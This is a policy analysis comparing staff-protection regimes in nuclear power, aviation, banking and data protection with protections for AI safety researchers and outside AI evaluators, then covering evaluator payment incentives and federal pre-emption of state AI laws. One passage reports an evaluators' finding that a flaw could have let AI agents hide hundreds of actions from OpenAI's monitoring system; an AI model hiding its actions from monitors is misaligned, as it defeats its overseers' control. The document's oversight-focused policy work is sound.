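The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. For decades the FAA appointed these representatives individually and dealt with them directly, although the manufacturer paid them. A 2005 rule let approved manufacturers set up their own certification units, choose the members and manage their work. Boeing moved to this arrangement in 2009.

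After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, the House Transportation Committee investigated how the FAA had approved the aircraft. Its final report, published in September 2020, included results from a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the representatives who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The figures show that many people responsible for protecting the public felt pressure from their employer, but they do not prove that company management made the pressure worse, because Boeing had apparently not run a similar survey under the older system.

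The FAA could already punish a company for this. In August 2020 it proposed $1.25 million in penalties against Boeing, mostly because members of the unit at its South Carolina factory reported to managers who were not supposed to supervise them. The FAA alleged that some of these managers had pressured unit members. That December Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's certification work, for example by threatening her or assigning her conflicting duties. The Act also restored the FAA's say in who joins the unit.

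An expert panel created by the Act reported in February 2024, after reading more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and conducting over 250 interviews. It found that Boeing had reorganised the unit in a way that reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But managers could still retaliate through pay decisions and the rankings that determine whom the company lays off first. A researcher at an AI developer could face the same kinds of retaliation, especially if much of her pay is in shares that the company awards each year.

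The ban has not stopped the pressure. In September 2025 the FAA proposed $3.1 million in penalties against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that an employee outside the unit had pressed a member to approve a 737 MAX that the member had found did not meet the required standards, so Boeing could deliver it on time. The penalties, which also covered many quality violations, equalled about 25 minutes of Boeing's 2024 revenue. However, the FAA did find out about the pressure, and it could cite it as a violation without waiting for Boeing to dismiss anyone. Most of the AI whistleblower laws would give a researcher little help at that stage.

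The FAA can take back work it has delegated to a manufacturer, which is a stronger sanction than a fine. It stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. FAA inspectors did the work instead, and the agency began to return some of it only in September 2025. It acted because of the crashes and production faults rather than the treatment of staff. But an AI regulator could adapt the sanction by refusing to accept a developer's own test results if the developer had punished a tester. The developer would stay in business but would have to wait for outsiders to repeat the tests.

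That would work only if the regulator had enough outsiders to do the testing. Without them, its threat would be no more believable than a threat to suspend the whole licence.

### Banking

The EU's Capital Requirements Directive requires banks to have a risk management function that is independent of the people who run the business and has enough authority, resources and access to the board. Under Article 76, a bank may not remove the head of risk without prior approval from the board members who supervise management. Since January 2026, an amendment has extended this protection to the heads of compliance and internal audit.

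The requirement makes it harder for a chief executive to dismiss a head of risk quietly after an argument. Directors must be told beforehand and can ask for the head of risk's side. But the regulator does not have to approve the dismissal, and the rule does not protect the analysts who work for the head of risk. A similar rule at OpenAI in October 2026 would have applied to the dismissal of Balesni, Korbak or Wang only if that person had been the head of the safety function.

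A British case from before the directive illustrates the main weakness. HBOS, a large bank, dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, in 2004. He later told Parliament that he had lost his job for warning the board that the bank was growing too fast. HBOS denied that this was the reason. The bank needed a government rescue in 2008, which suggests that his worry was justified but does not prove why he was dismissed. Board approval would have protected him only if the directors had been willing to overrule their chief executive while the bank was making large profits.

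The most useful banking case on sanctions concerns Barclays' chief executive, Jes Staley. In June 2016 the bank received anonymous letters criticising a senior employee whom Staley had helped to recruit. He twice asked the bank's security team to find out who had written them. The team sought help from an American law enforcement agency but did not identify the author. An employee told the board about the search in early 2017, and the board informed the regulators.

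In May 2018 two British regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430 for failing to act with due skill, care and diligence. Barclays also took back £500,000 of his bonus. The fine alone was about a sixth of what the bank paid him for 2017, and he could not treat it as a cost of doing business, as Boeing can treat a $3.1 million penalty. The regulators could fine him personally because British rules make named senior managers accountable for their own conduct. The regulators also required Barclays to report to them every year on how it handled whistleblowers.

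The case shows that a regulator can punish an attempt to identify a whistleblower even if the attempt fails and nobody loses a job. It is weaker evidence that fining executives deters retaliation. Staley kept his position until 2021, when he left over an unrelated matter, and other chief executives may have learned only not to put such requests in writing. Regulators learned of the search because a Barclays employee was willing to report the chief executive.

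An AI licence could include personal penalties of this kind. If the licence made a named executive responsible for leak investigations, such as OpenAI's in September 2026, that executive would have to make sure the investigations were not used to find people who had spoken to evaluators with permission.

### Data protection

Many organisations in the EU that handle personal data must appoint a data protection officer to advise them and check that they obey the law. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the organisation may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. It must also give the officer the necessary resources and a direct reporting line to its highest level of management. Regulators can fine an organisation up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules.

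Like most whistleblower laws, the EU's ban on dismissing data protection officers applies only when they are dismissed for doing their job, so a company can avoid it by giving another reason. German law is stricter. A company that is legally required to have a data protection officer may remove the officer from the role or end their employment only for just cause, meaning a reason serious enough to justify immediate dismissal. The protection against losing employment continues for a year after the officer leaves the role.

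The difference decided a case against Leistritz, a German engineering company. It hired a lawyer in January 2018 to lead its legal team and made her its data protection officer a few weeks later. In July it gave her notice because it was restructuring and planned to outsource its legal and data protection work. The EU rule alone might not have helped her, since Leistritz did not say it was dismissing her for her work as an officer. But German courts held the dismissal invalid because the restructuring was not just cause. In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that a country may require just cause for dismissing a data protection officer, as long as companies can still remove officers who are unqualified or do not do the job properly.

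*Leistritz* is the only case here in which a safety rule clearly defeated a reorganisation. Germany achieved this by changing what the employer had to prove. The officer did not have to show that the restructuring was a pretext, and the court did not need to determine her managers' motives. A similar rule at an AI developer would have helped a safety lead whose company closed her team and described the closure as integration.

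The rule still allows an officer to be removed. The chip maker X-FAB Dresden had a data protection officer who also chaired the works council, which represents employees. The company removed him as officer in December 2017 and repeated the decision in May 2018, when the GDPR took effect. In February 2023 the Court of Justice again accepted the German rule but held that an officer may not have another role that involves deciding why and how the organisation processes personal data. Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that June that the two roles were incompatible, so the removal was valid.

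The Leistritz officer waited just over four years for a final decision, and X-FAB waited five and a half. Such a delay would be a serious problem at an AI developer, whose models and research teams may have changed several times before the court decides. It would also be unfair to a company that had removed someone for leaking secrets and then had to keep paying her. The inspector in the model licence condition could settle most such cases sooner.

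Fines for violating an officer's independence have mostly concerned conflicts of interest. In 2022, for example, Berlin's regulator fined a retail group's subsidiary €525,000 because its data protection officer also managed two companies whose data processing he was supposed to check. Regulators can find such a conflict from an organisation chart, but it is much harder for them to tell when an officer has stopped raising objections for fear of retaliation.

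### How the four regimes compare

| | How wrongdoing comes to light | Sanctions used in practice | What happens if a company closes the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Workers complain to the NRC or the Labor Department, and inspectors visit the plant | Fines, and at Millstone a block on restarting reactors | The company must still have a quality-assurance function, but no rule fixes its size |
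| Aviation | The FAA questions unit members and inspects their work | Proposed fines, and the loss of delegated work for other failings | The company can no longer certify its own aircraft and must wait for the FAA |
| Banking | Staff report to the board or regulators | Fines on companies and individual managers | The bank must still have a risk function, and its board must approve the removal of the head |
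| Data protection | Officers sue, and regulators check their independence | Courts cancel dismissals, and regulators impose fines | The company must still have an officer if the law requires one, and in Germany a restructuring rarely justifies dismissal |

All four regimes depend heavily on someone inside the company speaking up. The NRC could visit Millstone at any time, yet workers brought it dozens of allegations a year. Barclays' regulators had extensive powers but learned about Staley's search from the bank. An AI regulator should therefore not expect inspections to replace protected reports. But interviewing many employees, as the FAA's expert panel did at Boeing, would make the regulator less dependent on a few brave ones.

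None of the regulators used its heaviest sanction to protect staff. The NRC did not revoke Millstone's licence, and the FAA did not close Boeing's certification unit. The sanctions that probably worked best made a company wait for something it wanted or cost a manager a noticeable part of his income. This supports blocking a new release before suspending a licence. But the evidence is limited, because regulators have rarely used either sanction in retaliation cases and no one can count the dismissals they prevented.

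The four regimes protect better against team closures than the whistleblower laws do, because they require companies to have a safety function. An aircraft manufacturer that shut its certification unit would delay its own aircraft, whereas OpenAI could close its Superalignment team in 2024 without losing permission to do anything. But even in the regulated industries, a company can usually keep the function while denying it the money or authority it needs. Appendix B requires sufficient authority and the GDPR requires necessary resources, and a company can argue for years about what either phrase means. The stated budget in the model licence condition would be easier to enforce.

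### What AI development shares with these industries

Frontier AI most resembles aviation. An AI regulator would have to rely on developers' researchers much as the FAA relies on Boeing's engineers. In both industries, delaying a launch can cost a great deal of money, and a safety employee who causes the delay may be unpopular with colleagues as well as managers. As in nuclear power, serious accidents are rare enough that a company could neglect safety for years without an obvious failure. Frontier AI also has only a few large developers, so a regulator could get to know each one well.

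The most important difference is that AI lacks a settled body of standards. The Boeing unit member who refused to approve the 737 MAX could point to requirements the aircraft did not meet. A bank's head of risk can cite capital rules, and a data protection officer can cite the GDPR. A safety researcher who thinks a model is too dangerous to release often has only her own judgement and a framework her employer wrote. Her manager can say they disagreed about a difficult question, and a regulator may be unable to show that the manager was wrong.

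A staff condition could still work before such standards exist if it covered honest concerns as well as breaches. An inspector would only have to decide whether the company had punished a researcher for saying a model was dangerous, not whether she was right. But the condition would protect the public less than it protected her job, because no rule would stop the company from recording her objection and releasing the model anyway.

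The NRC's proposed Appendix T would be open only to plants that repeat a design someone has already built and operated. Plants with new designs would have to keep using Appendix B. The reasoning is that inspectors can relax some checks once they know how a design performs. AI developers change their models' design and training much more often than reactor designs change, and the most capable model is by definition one that nobody has used before. By the NRC's reasoning, the people who test that model should have at least the stronger form of independence.

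AI also changes faster than any of the four industries. The Millstone order lasted more than two years, which is a short time in the life of a reactor, but an AI developer might release several generations of models in that time. A regulator that copied the order would therefore need to finish its first review in weeks. Developers have no equivalent of a reactor site where an inspector can watch the work, so a regulator would have to examine computer logs and internal messages, and would need staff who could understand them.

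Finally, companies in the other industries cannot easily avoid the rules. An operator cannot move a reactor to another country, and an airliner needs certification before it can carry passengers. An AI developer could move some research to an office outside the regulator's reach, or give safety work to contractors there. A condition on releasing a model would be harder to avoid than one on a workplace, provided it covered everyone who had tested the model, wherever they were.

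## Whether an evaluator can be independent of the developer that pays it

A regulator that distrusts a developer's own tests needs outsiders to repeat them. In most industries, the company being examined chooses the outsiders and pays them. The new laws on AI evaluators mostly allow this. They forbid closer ties, such as owning shares in the developer or being paid according to the result, but they let the developer hire a different evaluator the following year.

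### What an honest report costs an evaluator

A hypothetical evaluator has five clients that each pay it $10 million a year. It finds that one client's newest model can help with a dangerous cyberattack. If it reports this plainly, there is a 30% chance that the client will leave for at least three years, so the expected loss over those three years is 30% of $30 million, or $9 million. If it softens the finding and a regulator catches it, it loses its licence and all five clients, which would cost $150 million over the same period. Plain reporting is therefore the more profitable choice only if the chance of detection is above 6%.

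The size of the fee doesn't affect the threshold, because a larger fee raises both losses equally. But the threshold would fall from 15% with two clients to 1% with 30. A financial auditor can easily have 30 clients, but only a few companies train frontier models, so AI evaluators can't spread their risk in the same way.

The table changes who selects the evaluator, who pays it and what else it could lose.

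| Arrangement | Expected loss from an honest report | Chance of detection above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| The developer selects and pays | $9 million | 6% |
| The developer selects and pays, and each of the other four clients has a 10% chance of leaving too | $21 million | 14% |
| The developer selects and pays, and would also cancel $30 million a year of consulting | $36 million | 24% |
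| A central fund pays, but the developer selects | $9 million | 6% |
| The developer pays a fixed fee, but a regulator selects the evaluator for three years | Nothing | Any chance at all |

Paying an evaluator from a central fund does not by itself make it independent, because it still loses the work if the developer picks a rival. Who selects the evaluator matters more, since an evaluator that the developer cannot replace loses no fees by being honest, though it might still hope for a secret payment or a job. It also has little financial reason to work hard, because it earns the same fee for a careless report.

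Rechecking evaluations helps with both problems. If a regulator repeats one evaluation in five and recognises a softened finding half the time, the chance of detection is 10%. That is enough in the simplest case, but not if the evaluator fears losing its other clients. If a consulting contract is at stake, the regulator would have to repeat nearly half of all evaluations.

### The Gujarat experiment

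The best evidence on these incentives comes from pollution audits of factories. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many polluting plants to hire a certified auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 small and medium plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one for comparison.

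Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. A central fund, which they had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) per audit. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings, ranging from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

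Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, a common air pollutant, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit when the true figure was 59%. Many auditors probably never took the readings. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that cost about 40,000 to do properly, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*.

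Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from finding more honest auditors. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punishes most severely.

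Some false reporting continued under the new system. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, while the back-checks found only 14% in that range.

The experiment can't show which change produced the results, because every plant in the new system received all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the back-checks. Assigning auditors at random would do little good if the fee did not cover the cost of taking the readings. A government that copied only the central fund therefore could not cite the Gujarat experiment as evidence that the fund would work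 alone.

Three differences make the result harder to apply to AI. Two teams can measure the same chimney with the same equipment, while AI evaluators may honestly disagree about whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to assign. Its regulator also acted on evidence, and had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants in the year before the study. AI evaluators can at least save the model version they tested, their prompts and the results, so that another team can more easily repeat the test.

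### Rotation and credit ratings

Many governments have tried to keep auditors independent by making companies change them every few years. Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row, yet false reports were common. The rule limited how long a plant could keep a friendly auditor, but the plant could still dismiss a strict one after a year.

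Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since the 1970s. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that new auditors there needed about 17% more hours in their first year. The quality of audited earnings was also lower in the first three years after a change than later. A similar delay would be a serious problem for AI, because an evaluator that needed three years to understand a developer would be learning about models the developer had already replaced. Three former heads of the US financial markets regulator supported compulsory rotation when Congress reformed auditing in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

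Credit ratings give clearer evidence about the effect of payment. Rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, once made their money by selling ratings to investors. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in the early 1970s, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings. Once Standard & Poor's also charged issuers, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's. The increase was limited to bonds with larger expected fees or weaker credit, which is hard to explain unless the fees influenced the ratings.

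Kalkar and colleagues describe how, before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating for a package of mortgages could take it to another rating agency. Investors relied on the ratings and lost heavily when the housing market collapsed. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to new mortgage-backed and similar securities. The final law only ordered a study of the idea, and regulators never introduced the assignment system. Supporters of the same reform for AI should expect strong resistance, since Congress let banks keep choosing their raters even after a financial crisis.

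### How AI evaluators get access and money

Access to the model can matter more than the fee to an AI evaluator's independence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers usually grant access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. OpenAI, for example, chose which outside testers received useful access to its o3 model. It said in its answers to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that these testers, who included METR and Apollo Research, had received early versions as well as the final candidates for launch.

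METR and Apollo have opposite policies on payment. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research*. METR says donations fund most of its work and that it cannot accept them from employees of frontier AI companies. It does not appear to be short of money, since AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* puts the commitments it raised in six months of 2026 at about $71 million. Apollo generally asks for a fair market fee because it wants evaluation to become an established profession, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it takes no other grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. It also keeps staff off evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest.

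METR's policy rules out the fee, but METR still depends on developers. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that developers give it large amounts of free model use, and that several let it use their models for its own research even when it is not evaluating them. A developer could withdraw this access without breaking any payment rule. In a list of 22 METR assessments that runs to September 2026, 19 involved the developer of the model. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone can download. METR has therefore published very little about closed models without their developers' cooperation.

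*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computing power, funding or model access never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small and most of the projects did not inspect a frontier developer, so this supports the argument about METR only indirectly.

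METR and Redwood wrote that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Wanting developers to invite evaluators in future was enough to make them cautious, even without a fee.

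Donors can create a conflict of interest too. People who give to METR because they fear a catastrophe may be more impressed by an alarming report than a reassuring one. METR would then have a reason to exaggerate risks, although its need for access from developers gives it a reason to understate them.

The terms of recent work inside the companies vary widely.

| Work | Who pays the evaluator | Time and staff | What it may publish |
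|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | METR relies on donors | Three weeks, with one researcher from each | A broad summary, without independently disclosing what OpenAI redacted |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | METR relies on donors | Six people | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it may dispute in public |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Apollo generally charges a market fee | Six people for four months | Two reports, with limits on what it learns from staff |
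| Accenture at Anthropic, announced in September 2026 | Anthropic | Not settled in early October | Not settled in early October |

In the summer pilot at OpenAI, both researchers had an escort on site and used company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report that the public has not seen, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The published summary was still critical, describing a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws in its working safeguards, but the evaluators have not checked the fixes.

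OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, after both the pilot and the Hugging Face report. This is some evidence that the 30% risk in the invented example is too high for a developer that wants to find its own faults, or that would face public criticism for dropping a well-known evaluator. But OpenAI chose a narrower task than METR had proposed, and a developer can punish an evaluator or protect itself by rehiring it for a narrower task.

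The rules on staff interviews could weaken Apollo's reports. According to thezvi, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over testimony about its own managers. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

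Accenture has the closest commercial ties to a developer. Anthropic funds its evaluation directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic said later in October that its independent evaluators may not take its funding, and it is unclear how the Accenture arrangement fits that rule. Accenture has a reason to be honest because it has a reputation to protect with thousands of other customers. But like the evaluator with the consulting contract, it could lose unrelated business from Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire, another of its evaluators, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned it down, thezvi writes.

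Evaluators and developers also hire from the same small group. Kalkar and colleagues cite research warning that shared friends, employers and ideas could lead both sides to overlook the same risks. *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Miles Brundage, used to work at OpenAI. Such experience helps an evaluator know where to look, but a former employee may also have friends at the company and own shares in it. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard would exclude anyone who owns shares in the company under evaluation, or whose close relative does. Anthropic's stock market listing in November should make this rule easier to satisfy, because its former employees can sell their shares once any restrictions expire.

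### The dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the companies and to give them editorial freedom. Amodei said that outsiders should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, on 5 October, both companies were still privately seeking strict editorial control. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

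Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The strongest evidence in the report is a contract that Reuters saw, because it does not depend on anonymous sources' memories. The contract can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, so much depends on who decides what is confidential.

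The companies worried most that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time. The second measure would make the payment problem worse, because an evaluator with fewer clients has more to lose from offending each of them. Observation would make staff less willing to speak openly.

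Evaluators had set out their minimum terms in a public letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The terms were control over findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR's agreement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, gave METR most of the control and access that the letter requested. This was a success for evaluators, but it depended on the bargaining position of one well-funded nonprofit at a time when both companies were under public pressure. A new evaluator without that bargaining position or public pressure would start under Anthropic's approval rule.

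### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | Pressure it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pool funded by a levy | Dependence on one developer's fees | A new law and a body to run the fund |
| Assignment by a regulator | Shopping for a lenient evaluator | Officials may choose badly or politically |
| Fixed terms that cannot be renewed | Fear of losing work during the term | Each new team must learn the developer's systems |
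| Limits on dismissal | Removal after a bad finding | A developer may have to keep a poor evaluator for longer |
| Publication rights | Private suppression of findings | Greater risk to trade secrets |
| Legal safe harbour | Lawsuits and account bans against uninvited researchers | Criminals may pose as researchers |

Kalkar and colleagues propose the most complete version of a pool. Developers would pay a compulsory fee, and an administrator would choose the evaluator, assign the work and pay for it. Neither developers nor evaluators would help govern the administrator. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests that neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block. Like the Gujarat system, the proposal covers selection, payment and rechecking.

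Funding should not be a serious obstacle. In the invented example, five evaluations at $10 million each and one repeat would cost $60 million a year. If each developer had revenue of $3 billion a month, a levy of about 0.03% would cover this. Honest audits in Gujarat cost nearly twice the old price, and better evaluations might likewise cost more, perhaps several times the $10 million assumed here, but the levy would still be small.

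The existing funds that Kalkar and colleagues cite as models do only part of what they propose. American public companies pay a compulsory fee to support the board that oversees their auditors, but they still choose and pay the auditors themselves. Drug companies help to pay for the government's review of their medicines. These examples show that a government can collect the money, but not whether a pool that assigns private evaluators would work. The industry could also press the legislature to keep the levy too low for thorough evaluations.

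A regulator can assign evaluators without creating a pool. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an outside review of a financial firm and choose the expert itself, while the firm pays. A similar power for AI would be quicker to set up than a pool and would stop developers from choosing their own evaluators. But it would carry the same political risk as licensing, so the regulator should publish its reasons for each choice or draw at random from evaluators with the right skills.

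A fixed term protects an evaluator better than a rotation rule if the developer cannot end it early. The term should not be renewable, because an evaluator hoping for renewal has a reason to please the developer as the term nears its end. Two years might be a fair compromise for AI, with the outgoing team staying on for a few months to explain the systems to its successor.

Limits on dismissal are useful where the developer still chooses its evaluator. If such limits reduced the chance of losing the client from 30% to 10%, the detection threshold in the simplest case would fall from 6% to 2%. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about posts on its platforms, has such protection. Meta placed an initial $130 million in a trust it cannot revoke, and trustees must agree before anyone ends a board member's contract. The board still relies on Meta to add money later. An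 AI developer could also keep an evaluator but delay its access to records, so a limit on dismissal needs to include a duty to provide records on time.

An evaluator's publication rights need not cover its full report. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full report to the developer and the oversight body, and giving the public a statement of what the evaluator tested, what it concluded and what it could not assess. An evaluator should also be free to reveal that the developer redacted something, which METR and Redwood could not do on their own after the summer pilot. Evaluators may still choose not to use such rights, as METR and Redwood's caution over the Hugging Face report suggests.

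Uninvited researchers have no client to lose, but the developer can close their accounts or threaten to sue. American law allows civil claims and criminal charges for entering a computer without permission, and it can be unclear whether a researcher who breaks a chatbot's safeguards has done so. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise not to sue or suspend people who do such research in good faith. Brundage and colleagues want governments to help create targeted protections for researchers who follow established good practice.

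A safe harbour is probably the cheapest of these remedies, since it needs no fund and no licensed evaluators. The risk is that someone seeking help with a weapon could claim to be testing the model. Developers could reduce this risk by having researchers register beforehand and report dangerous results privately first. But a safe harbour covers only what the public can use, so it would not have helped anyone examine the internal records of the Hugging Face attack.

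### The shortage of evaluators

Nearly all these remedies need more qualified people than the field has. Repeating one evaluation in five, for example, would add about a fifth to the work. METR's six-person team at Anthropic already has a great deal to read. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes a security consultant who argues, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He compares them with the teams of resident examiners at large banks.

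Strict independence rules could make the shortage of evaluators worse. Brundage and colleagues want a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Suppose 40 of 100 qualified evaluators had recently left five developers, eight from each. A rule barring those 40 from evaluating any developer would leave only 60 people able to work. A rule barring them only from evaluating their former employer would leave each developer with 92 possible evaluators. The narrower rule excludes far fewer people and still addresses the most obvious conflict of interest, though it wouldn't stop someone from evaluating a rival developer they hope will hire them.

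A government could begin with the rechecks. Gujarat used engineering colleges that never competed for the audits they were checking, and the British and American governments already have AI testing institutes that could do the same job. Their staff would need competitive salaries and legal access to the saved models. The institutes could recheck a few important findings each year while private evaluators trained more people. Once there were enough evaluators, the government could start assigning them at random.

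## How protections are weakened or removed, and what makes them last

A government can later weaken or remove protections for safety staff or evaluators, sometimes without repealing anything. Congress can override a state's law, and an agency can stop enforcing a rule that is still in force. How easily this happens depends largely on the kind of protection the government chose.

### Pre-emption by Congress

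Most American protections written specifically for AI staff and evaluators are in state laws, so Congress could remove several of them at once. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, went furthest. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, for three years it would have displaced any state or local law that specifically targets AI model development. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that this could override three state laws on frontier developers.

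The FRONTIER bill, which followed in July, is narrower. Broadband Breakfast reports that section 9(b) would forbid "new substantive obligations" under state law on what developers disclose about risk, who audits them and how they report incidents. The section does not list retaliation, so California's ban on punishing whistleblowers would probably survive. A clause protecting staff in a state contract probably would too, because the bill preserves states' rules for their own purchases. The bill would probably override the yearly audit that Illinois requires.

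The word "new" makes it unclear whether the clause covers existing state laws. On an ordinary reading, states could keep them. But the July summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists SB 53 and the frontier laws of New York and Illinois as the kind of statute the clause targets, and legislators had passed all three before the bill appeared.

If SB 53's transparency rules no longer applied, staff in California would lose less protection than it seems. The federal FRONTIER bill would also require large developers to follow their safety frameworks, and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects staff who report violations of federal law as well as state law.

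The bill could leave a gap between the state and federal rules, because large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027 and the clause applied immediately, a Californian who reported a skipped test before March 2028 might have no breach to cite. In comments that Capitol Releases published with Trahan's announcement, AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, asked for state laws to stand until the federal replacements are ready, which would close the gap.

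Trahan's rewrite would let more protective state laws survive, but its full text will need a test for which law is more protective. If a federal rule covers contractors but gives workers 90 days to complain, while a state rule covers only employees but gives them three years, neither is clearly more protective. Congress could avoid years of litigation by exempting state retaliation laws from pre-emption altogether.

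From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 67 there and up to 290 in the House. Trahan will therefore need some Republican support. Without it, deadlock in Congress would block a new federal protection but keep the existing state laws in force.

Congress has already refused to override state AI laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because some supporters of the moratorium voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

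Anthropic's draft bill could also displace some state rules, because some states already regulate the testing and outside evaluation it would require. This could happen even if the bill doesn't explicitly override them, since federal law prevails wherever a company cannot obey both. The draft was still a proposal in December, and whoever introduces it could protect state rules on retaliation by adding a single sentence.

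The technology industry's argument for one national rulebook is reasonable, but it has little bearing on rules against retaliation. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, points to states that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they would need to do it. He argues that such inconsistencies cost small businesses most. Rules on retaliation rarely conflict like this, and a developer with staff in five states can satisfy all five sets of rules by following the strictest. CCIA also estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that is tax revenue it expects from faster adoption of AI, which a ban on dismissing whistleblowers would hardly affect.

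### Federal pressure without a statute

The Trump administration has also acted on its own against state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that an executive order of December 2025 directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. It also reports that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's AI Act as pre-empted where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme.

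EPIC, a privacy group, replies that neither the president nor the commission can erase a state law. EPIC is probably right that an executive order or a policy statement cannot do so, and by late November neither the task force nor the commission's theory seems to have produced a court ruling. But federal pressure can weaken a state law without a ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

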